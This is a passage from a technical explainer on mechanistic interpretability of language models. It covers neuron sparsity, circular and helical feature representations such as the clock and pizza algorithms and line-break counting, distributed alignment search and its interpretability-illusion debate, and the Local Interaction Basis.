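Tigges and colleagues' November measurements answer Potts at least partly, but they answer Hilton much less, because a network of readable neurons can still be far too large to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) quantified this problem by reversing the sparsity test. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in the Gemma 3 family, which fits Cammarata's view that larger models are not more tangled. But the number needed rises in every family of ordinary, "dense" models tested.

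| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A person reading one neuron description per second would need more than three days to cover the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses on a single token, but a particular prediction may depend on far fewer. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce, an AI research group, with showing in 2025 that neuron circuits can be both sparse and faithful.

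They also question how typical Goodfire's model is. Tigges and colleagues left out the model's shared expert, a small MLP that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When all the neurons are ranked together, it needs 12 per cent to stay within the same loss, which is still sparse but less so than 7.8 per cent.

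The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore probably came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

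### Between the neurons

A description of layers as steps must also include the links between them. One neuron affects a later one directly through the dot products of its output vector w with the later neuron's two weight vectors. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so there are hundreds of billions of such pairs. Even when both neurons are well described, a large dot product between them may be useless interference, like the weight from "IN" to "utions" in Turner and colleagues' tiny model. Goodfire looks at links that matter on actual text, and Cammarata's agents have gone through as many as 100,000 attribution graphs, each a diagram of what contributed to the output on one prompt.

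Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If so, a neuron's contribution needs little translation to be read at a later layer. Early layers are the most likely exception, because the J-lens and logit-lens vectors in Claude pointed in quite different directions there. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, though these mostly represent related concepts. A fact can therefore have readable parts even if no single neuron represents the whole fact.

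*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* uses single neurons for detection and steering. Neurons chosen by what activates them and what they write detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. The weaker detection suggests that some properties people care about are spread over several neurons, which a trained classifier can combine.

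The residual stream has no neurons, so Goodfire's results give no reason to read it along its own axes. They do provide a list of directions in the stream, one for each neuron's output, but there are many more directions than dimensions. Suppose that three neurons each detect one colour and write along the three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier example. Each neuron is perfectly readable, but the activations (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) add the same vector to the stream. No later layer can tell from that vector which activations produced it, although a researcher who has recorded the neurons can. Finding readable neurons therefore does not rule out superposition in the stream.

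Attention heads have no neurons either, because no activation function acts on the individual entries of their queries, keys or values. If an earlier MLP wrote the information that a head moves, descriptions of that MLP's neurons can help identify it. To explain why the head attends to one token rather than another, a researcher still has to find coordinates for its queries and keys.

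## Curved coordinates: circles, helices and counting curves

Useful coordinates for an attention head have to make the dot products between its queries and keys readable. Researchers have found coordinates that do this for some quantities, such as the number of characters in a line or the day of the week, by treating each quantity as a position on a curve.

### Positions instead of lengths

The simplest way to store a number is as a length along one direction, but this works badly for a large range of values in a transformer. If the counts from 1 to 150 were equally spaced along a ray, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and normalisation removes most differences in length. A linear map can also do little with positions on a line except stretch them, whereas it can rotate positions on a circle.

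A manifold is a set of points that looks like ordinary flat space from close up, as a curve looks like a line and a sphere like a plane. A feature manifold is the set of points in a network's activation space that represent the different values of one quantity. A curve is one-dimensional because a single number fixes a point on it, but a circle needs two dimensions to bend in and a helix needs three.

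Curved coordinates can simplify maps that linear coordinates cannot. For example, no real basis makes a quarter-turn of the plane diagonal, but in polar coordinates it adds 90 degrees to the angle.

### Modular addition as rotation

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a modulus p. To turn it into geometry, choose a whole number k, the frequency, and place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. Adding p to a then adds k full turns, which changes nothing. To add b, rotate by b's angle. If u and v are the angles of a and b, the result has the coordinates

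cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v,
sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v.

With p = 7 and k = 1, the number 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. Their vectors are (−0.901, 0.434) and (−0.223, −0.975). The formulas give (0.623, 0.782), the point at 51.4 degrees, which is the position of 1. This is correct because 3 + 5 = 8, and 8 wraps around to 1.

For a fixed b, the formulas multiply a's vector by a rotation matrix. But b varies, so the network has to multiply coordinates of the two inputs together, which a weighted sum cannot do. It also has to turn the final angle into an answer, and can do so by giving each candidate c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is the right answer.

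Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this method in a one-layer transformer with p = 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon got all of those right, but needed about 10,000 passes through the data before it could add the other pairs. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves, to the trained embedding matrix. Only six frequencies had a noticeable amplitude, and the later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

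A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Only the right answer gets the top score at all five frequencies, so it has the highest total when the scores are added.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account at several points in the network. The matrix from MLP neurons to output scores had almost exactly ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The MLP's activations along these directions closely matched the cosines and sines of the sum a + b. The five-wave formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores.

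They also edited the network. Keeping only the ten directions of the MLP's activations halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the loss of about 4.7 from a uniform guess. The improvement shows that the formula describes the part of the network that works and leaves out some of the network's noise.

### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the "clock" and describe a rival that needs no multiplication. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention weights are constant. Both arranged the numbers in circles, but the network with constant attention could only add or average the two vectors. The average is

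cos((u − v)/2) · (cos((u + v)/2), sin((u + v)/2)).

The average of the two points lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum modulo p. With p = 7, the average of the points for 3 and 5 is (−0.562, −0.271). The average for 0 and 1, which have the same sum modulo 7, is (0.812, 0.391). Both averages lie on the same line, on opposite sides of the centre. The network therefore has to determine which line the average is on, like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it.

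Absolute values are enough for this because they stay the same when the point moves to the opposite side of the centre, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. If t is the angle of the average, then |cos t| − |sin t| roughly follows cos 2t, which is the cosine of the full sum. The resulting score for a candidate c is the clock's score multiplied by |cos((u − v)/2)|.

This factor makes the pizza method unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the network with constant attention. With only one of its circles, the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely at particular differences between the inputs. With three, it got 91.4 per cent right. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the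 variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks whose attention mixed the constant and ordinary kinds. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the solutions switched from pizzas to clocks, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task had circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. So we can't infer a network's coordinates from its task alone, even when it performs the task perfectly.

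In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction between clocks and pizzas. They describe the input to each first-layer MLP neuron as a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency. They prove that if the two waves always have the same phase (the same starting point), the inputs to all neurons of one frequency depend only on the sum of the two circle vectors, as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, the inputs preserve both vectors separately, which gives a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

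In hundreds of trained networks, ordinary and constant attention both produced the pizza's disc. A "clock" network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues also produced the disc. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side produced the torus. The paper concludes that the pure clock does not occur naturally. It regards all of these networks as variants of one solution because the disc is a linear projection of the torus.

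This is good evidence that the first layer's geometry is more uniform than it seemed. It does not explain the networks with no circles, because the proof assumes that the neurons respond in waves. It also does not explain where the frequencies come from. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of the network that happen to start with favourable random values come to dominate during training. Anyone reading a particular network therefore has to measure its frequencies.

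### Counting characters in a line

The best example from a production language model is the prediction of line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper that predates the J-lens, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, which do not come with a character count.

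The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 stream vectors for each character count. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, with six dimensions holding 95 per cent of their variance. A straight-line readout predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. This is compatible with a curve, since a point's height on a helix also shows how far along the helix it is. Ten sparse features, each active over its own range of counts, together cover the curve and serve as rough local coordinates.

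The newline tokens carry a similar curve for the width of the line they end. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the two curves. Each head's query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product is then large when the line is nearly full, so the head attends to the newline.

A simplified version with circles shows why this works. If each character takes up 2 degrees, a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. Exactly 8 characters remain, so a head that rotates the count by 16 degrees lines it up with the width and gets the largest possible dot product, 1. The same rotation works for a count of 52 and a width of 60. If both quantities were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and 42 × 50 is smaller than 52 × 60 even though 8 characters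 remain in both cases.

One circle separates nearby counts poorly. With 20 characters left instead of 8, the dot product is still cos 24° = 0.91. If a second circle gives each character 10 degrees, its dot product for the same two counts is cos 120° = −0.5, and the average over both circles falls to about 0.2. But the second circle repeats every 36 characters, which creates a smaller false peak at that distance.

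In the real curve too, the similarity between two counts falls and then partly recovers as the gap between them grows, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call "ringing". They show that it arises when many distinguishable positions have to fit into a few dimensions. Waves like those in modular addition describe the curve nearly as well as the best possible axes, explaining at most 10 per cent less of the variance. Unlike a perfect circle, the curve represents large counts less precisely than small ones.

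A single boundary head is not enough either, since one such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, producing a curve in two dimensions that separates all the relevant distances. After finding one of these heads, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others.

Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word, and Gurnee and colleagues think the final decision also involves steps they haven't identified.

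The count comes from several heads in the first two layers. At the start of a line, each head attends to the previous newline, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is roughly the number of tokens times their average length, about four characters, with a correction if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Five heads in the first layer already predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Each head's output lies along a nearly straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together.

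Several interventions support this account. Deleting the counting subspace in an early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a newline, and had little effect otherwise. In one prompt, the line had used 42 of its 50 allowed characters and the next word was "aluminum", which needs ten with its space and full stop. Subtracting the average vector for a count of 42 and adding the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, and an edit within the six dimensions was enough.

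The researchers also tried to make the model's prediction fail. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose drew attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect, but pairs that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is stronger evidence for the mechanism than a good fit, because the researchers used it to predict an error on unusual text.

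T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the setup on open models and found that size alone does not determine how well a model handles line breaks. Sparse features again had hill-shaped responses to position, but their automatically generated labels often did not reflect their role in counting.

### Number helices

Language models also seem to combine a straight direction with circles when they add ordinary numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the vector for a number a as a matrix times the list

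a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry grows steadily, and each pair of entries after it goes around a circle once every T numbers. The circle with T = 10 tracks the last digit, so 37 and 47 have the same position on it. With one circle this would be an ordinary helix, and the version with four circles is called a generalised helix.

To test it, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's vector with the one the helix gives for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. They compared this with inserting the right number's real vector, and with inserting a version of the real vector that kept only its nine most important dimensions.

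| Task | Real vector | Nine dimensions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix does well on addition and subtraction but worse than the nine dimensions on the last three tasks, so the model probably represents something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula is probably not flexible enough to fit anything.

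Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the clock. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. However, they could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices, so they have good coordinates before and after the most important step but no formula for it. Caution is warranted because the pizza networks also start with circles and end with the right sum, but do not use the clock.

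### Days, months and the gaps between them

A two-dimensional feature may be just a pair of one-dimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. A circle is irreducible because, however one rotates it, knowing the first coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the second.

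Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by clustering the directions of sparse autoencoders. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems that require adding to a day or month. They report that moving a model's activation vector along the circle changed its answer in the predicted way. The circles are still linear in one sense, since each lies in a flat plane.

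They also reported that phrases for earlier or later times shift a day towards its neighbours, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in three models and found seven separate states. When they moved the vector around the circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, activations in later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. The Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28 was smallest at the seven days, and these stable regions extended outwards like spokes.

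The time of day was almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday circle. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle. Clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the day along the circle had almost no effect, while an equally large move outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the vectors clustered at the seven days.

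This doesn't rule out calculating with the circle. A rotation by a seventh of a turn moves each day to the next, and Nanda and colleagues' network calculated with circles that had only 113 points. But a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday doesn't stand for Monday evening. Gupta and colleagues also cite work showing that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute.

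Other concepts may really be continuous. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving along the curves for colours and temperatures changes a model's descriptions smoothly. But in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, moving the vector at layer 28 changed the output more smoothly than moving it at layer 2, so a smooth response near the end of a model is weak evidence about how earlier layers represent a concept.

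### Belief states

A network can also represent its uncertainty geometrically. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state, and together these probabilities are its belief state. They add up to 1, so with three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle.

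If η is the current belief as a row of probabilities, and T_x is the matrix of probabilities for moving between states while emitting the symbol x, then the new belief is

ηT_x / (the sum of the entries of ηT_x).

For one of the processes, repeating this for every possible sequence produces a fractal, a pattern with detail at every scale. Shai and colleagues calculated this fractal in advance, then looked for a linear projection of the stream that matched it. They found one that reproduced it closely, even though the transformer was trained only to predict the next symbol. The coordinates here are ordinary probabilities along flat directions, and only the set of points is intricate. The match shows what the stream contains, but not how attention and the MLPs carry out the update.

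In language models, curved coordinates may not combine by simple addition. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how models represent the mean and spread of a distribution. When one varies and the other stays fixed, the representation traces a curve. But when both change, adding a shift for the mean to a shift for the spread does not give the right vector, so the two curves are not enough to describe the surface they lie on.

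### What made these cases tractable

In all of these studies, the researchers could name the quantity and vary it at will. This let them average out everything else in the activation vectors or compare the vectors with a known formula. Few concepts in a language model are this easy to name and vary. Gurnee and colleagues note that their approach becomes difficult when nobody knows how to parameterise a concept.

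Even for character counts, the researchers' first attempt failed. They trained probes for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly, and looked for a single direction. They found the curves only after using sparse features to work out where to look. Describing the counts as curves let them replace many interactions between features with one rotation, which reduced what they call the "complexity tax" of describing a model in small pieces.

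Curves in more dimensions will be harder to find without such clues. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) decoded the positions of objects in the night sky from models with around 100 billion parameters. The positions formed a sphere, with a median error between 12 and 21 degrees in most models. They knew the map of the sky beforehand. A decoder alone also can't show whether a model uses the sphere to answer questions.

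The modular-addition network comes closest to meeting the five criteria for a coordinate description. Its coordinates and most of its steps have formulas, edits confirm them, and they hold for every input, but the network has only one layer, so it is a weak test of composition. The line-break study is a stronger test because it follows a quantity through several steps of a large model and across many line widths. Its description still has gaps, such as how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ. It also covers only a few dimensions of the stream, and the researchers relied on sparse features alone to describe how the model chooses the next word.

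## Searching for coordinates by intervention and by sparse links

The researchers who studied line breaks knew which quantity they were looking for, but they still found its coordinates partly by trial and error. An alternative is to state in advance what good coordinates should achieve and search for them by optimisation. Researchers have tried two criteria. The first is that swapping a coordinate's value between two inputs should change the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. The second is that each coordinate should depend on only a few coordinates in the previous layer.

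### Swapping variables between two runs

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher writes an algorithm that might solve the network's task, with named intermediate variables. DAS then searches for a rotation of one layer's activation space that puts each variable on a few axes of its own.

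The test of a rotation is the interchange intervention. It needs two inputs, a base and a source. The network runs on both, and the researcher replaces the base's values along the chosen axes with the source's values. The base run then continues to the output. If the axes hold the variable, the output should be what the algorithm would return if that variable, and nothing else, took its value from the source. With R for the rotation and P for the matrix that keeps the chosen axes and sets the others to zero, the new activation vector is

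h_new = R⁻¹[(I − P)Rh_base + PRh_source].

The rotation is a change of coordinates, and the swap is an intervention. The axes not assigned to any variable hold everything the algorithm leaves out. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the subspace they span as causally irrelevant. Because these axes are included, the new coordinates describe the whole vector, unlike the few lens vectors that made up the J-space.

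DAS finds R by gradient descent and leaves the network's weights unchanged. It trains R to raise the probability that the network, after a swap, gives the same output as the algorithm after the matching swap. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, summed over many pairs of base and source. The researcher has to choose how many axes each variable gets, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this too. The final score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and algorithm agree.

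A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation matters. A network has to output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its first layer rotates the input by 20 degrees, and its output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, which counts as true if it is positive. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and checks that both are true. With (0,1) as the base input and (1,1) as the source, the hidden vectors are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's first variable with the source's should give "true", but replacing the first neuron's value gives (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, which counts as false. If we first undo the rotation, the hidden vectors become (0,1) and (1,1). Replacing the first coordinate then gives (1,1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28) and gives an output of 0.08, which counts as true. The algorithm therefore describes the network correctly,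 but its variables lie along rotated directions rather than individual neurons.

Geiger and colleagues then trained a three-layer network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. The table gives the interchange accuracy for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight axes per variable, where guessing would score about 0.5.

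| Proposed variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Equality of the first pair only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both equalities, best groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the first layer, the equalities have their own axes, which no group of neurons matches. A second search, inside the axes for the first equality, found no separate place for the first object's identity, so the network seems to store the relation itself. These scores are the best of three runs and come from the training data, so they are somewhat optimistic.

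The second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead. The language model BERT had to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found axes in layer 9 for whether the sentence contains a negation and for whether one word implies the other, with a score of 1.00. But the axes for the implication split almost perfectly into one part for each word. Swapping axes that hold both words also swaps any relation that later layers compute from them, so the test could not distinguish a stored relation from the two separate words that BERT had stored.

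DAS also gives high scores on larger language models. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) cite scores of around 85 per cent for Alpaca on a simple reasoning task, even on inputs unlike those used for the search.

### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, object that a swap can produce the right output through a direction the network does not use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. The hidden vector is (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. The third neuron carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, because it is always zero on real inputs but would affect the output if it were nonzero.

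Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, and we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1. The two hidden vectors, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), differ along this direction only because of the disconnected first neuron, whose value differs by 4. The swap adds half of that difference to each of the first two neurons and gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. Swapping the third neuron would give the same output. The swap along (1, 1, 0) works by using the source's value in the disconnected neuron to change the dormant second neuron, which then affects the output.

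A transformer's MLP allows many such combinations. In GPT-2 Small its hidden layer has 3,072 neurons and its output only 768 dimensions, so the second matrix discards at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions. Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers read it and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing.

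They used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it, then tested both on names and sentence patterns not used in the search. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 per cent means the average preference is gone, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

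| What the swap replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the part of the direction that the next matrix discards. Replacing the whole hidden vector, including any position signal, makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, as one would expect from a dormant pathway. The stream direction passes both tests, although the three main heads that copy names give only an approximation of the part that later components read. This direction is also close to the one to which those heads' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine of 0.78. DAS can therefore find directions that the model uses. The stream is a safer place to look because everything that reaches later layers at that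 position has to pass through it.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts. Swapping a single direction in an MLP of GPT-2 XL could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared once they removed the disconnected part. They also showed that such a swap has nearly the same effect as a well-known method for editing facts, adding a rank-one matrix to one weight matrix. This may explain why that method works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

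Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They point out that natural activation vectors usually vary along directions that the next matrix discards, so a valid direction can have a large disconnected part. In the copying network, they apply the test to the third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the remainder alone, the swap changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so even this direction fails the test.

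This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues swap along the line that the remainder spans, which means scaling it to length 1. The remainder points along (0, 2, 1), the output weights, so after rescaling the swap gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues expect this rescaling to make the failure worse, but here it removes the failure. The test still can't separate good directions from bad ones, because the remainder of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also points along (0, 2, 1) and also gives 5. This happens because the copying network has only one output, so it doesn't count against the GPT-2 experiment, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

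Makelov and colleagues concede that no axes are special in the purely linear hidden layer of their example, and that a suitable rotation gives the misleading direction the role of the genuine one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, but the architecture keeps these separate.

The two sides also disagree about how to measure success. The direction in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues take as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a task, so halving the preference is a large effect for one of them. Even if Wu and colleagues are right, a low score would rule out only directions with weak effects, because a dormant pathway can also change the model's answer outright. A high interchange accuracy is therefore more convincing if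 replacing the whole vector has a similar effect and if earlier components write to the direction on ordinary inputs.

### Why the map has to be simple

DAS need not use rotations. Geiger and colleagues note that any invertible and differentiable map would do in principle, and curved maps might seem preferable, since networks can arrange numbers on circles and helices. Sutter, Minder and colleagues, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens if we allow them. They prove that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

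1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different vectors.
3. Every possible output is reachable from some vector at every layer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.

The assumptions are fairly mild. The second is the kind of property that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for transformers. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

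Roughly, the result holds because a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table if every input has its own vector. It identifies the input from the vector and writes the values of the algorithm's variables into the new coordinates. A swap then usually produces a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The inverse map can send this combination to any vector, including one that makes the network return whatever the algorithm requires. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, and the network only has to be able to produce the required outputs. Testing by intervention thus has the same problem as absorbing a layer into the coordinates.

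Sutter and colleagues also show that such maps can be learned. They replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. On the task with two pairs of objects, the decline in deeper layers disappeared, and scores were over 80 per cent even when the network being studied had random weights. For the sentences about Mary and John, they trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and proposed an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. Scores were perfect for models with random weights. They were also high for trained models too small to do the task, although the theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task.

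A curved map that has only memorised its training cases should fail on new ones. The maps did fail when the training and test sentences had no names in common. This suggests that new inputs can expose at least some vacuous maps, but it is not a complete answer, since the maps had no trouble with new sentences that used familiar names. The score for one proposed variable, the identity of the first object, stayed near 50 per cent under every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, so a low score does not prove that a variable is absent.

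The restriction to rotations is therefore part of what DAS claims about a network. A high score is evidence that the network follows the algorithm and keeps its variables in flat subspaces at right angles to one another. Without the condition on subspaces, the claim that the network follows the algorithm would be almost empty. The restriction still allows curved representations, because a flat subspace can contain a curve, like the one for Claude's character counts. A rotation fails when two variables share the same dimensions and no flat subspace can separate them.

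Some evidence supports restricting the map to rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the score for rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but could not build an argument on it, partly because rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Rotations also become more flexible as the space gains dimensions. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks, it achieved nothing in small ones, but its score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Therefore, a rotation found in a space of thousands of dimensions also needs a comparison with a random network.

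### The Local Interaction Basis

DAS can only confirm an algorithm that someone has already thought of, whereas the second criterion, sparse links between layers, doesn't require one. If each coordinate of a layer depends on only a few coordinates of the previous layer, a person can follow the links one at a time. But an unrestricted change of coordinates can always make a layer's links sparse, so here too the result is meaningful only if the changes of coordinates are simple.

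Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, in *The Local Interaction Basis*, allow one linear map per layer and no more coordinates than dimensions. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect each layer's activation vectors over a dataset, subtract the average, and rotate to the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most.
2. Drop the directions with almost no variation and rescale the others to have variance 1.
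3. Starting from the last layer and working backwards, compute the Jacobian from each layer to the new coordinates of the next at every data point. Stack these matrices on top of each other and rotate to the right singular vectors of the result.
4. Drop the directions whose singular values are close to zero, and multiply every other coordinate by its singular value.

Dropping directions makes the map irreversible, but this is meant to remove only directions along which the data don't vary or that the next layer doesn't use. Multiplying by the singular values gives the most influential coordinates the largest scale.

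The XOR network shows an advantage of stacking Jacobians over averaging them. Its two slopes, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), cancel when averaged but not when stacked as rows of a matrix. The matrix's right singular vectors point along (1, 1), with singular value 2, and along (1, −1), with singular value 0, so the method correctly keeps the sum x + y and drops the difference. At a single data point, singular vectors always give the sparsest possible links, but Bushnaq and colleagues have not proved this for a whole dataset.

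They measure the links with integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient of a later coordinate with respect to an earlier one as the earlier vector grows from zero to its actual value, then multiplies the average by the earlier coordinate. They remove links from the weakest upwards, count how many the network needs to keep its performance, and compare that count with the one for principal components alone.

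In five transformers trained on addition modulo 113, the new basis needed fewer links than principal components across the attention layer in every model, but across the MLP in only three. It also included fewer directions with no effect on the output. In the middle layer, the principal components of the five models included about 14 such directions and the new basis only three. But its coordinates were no more likely than principal components to correspond to a single frequency.

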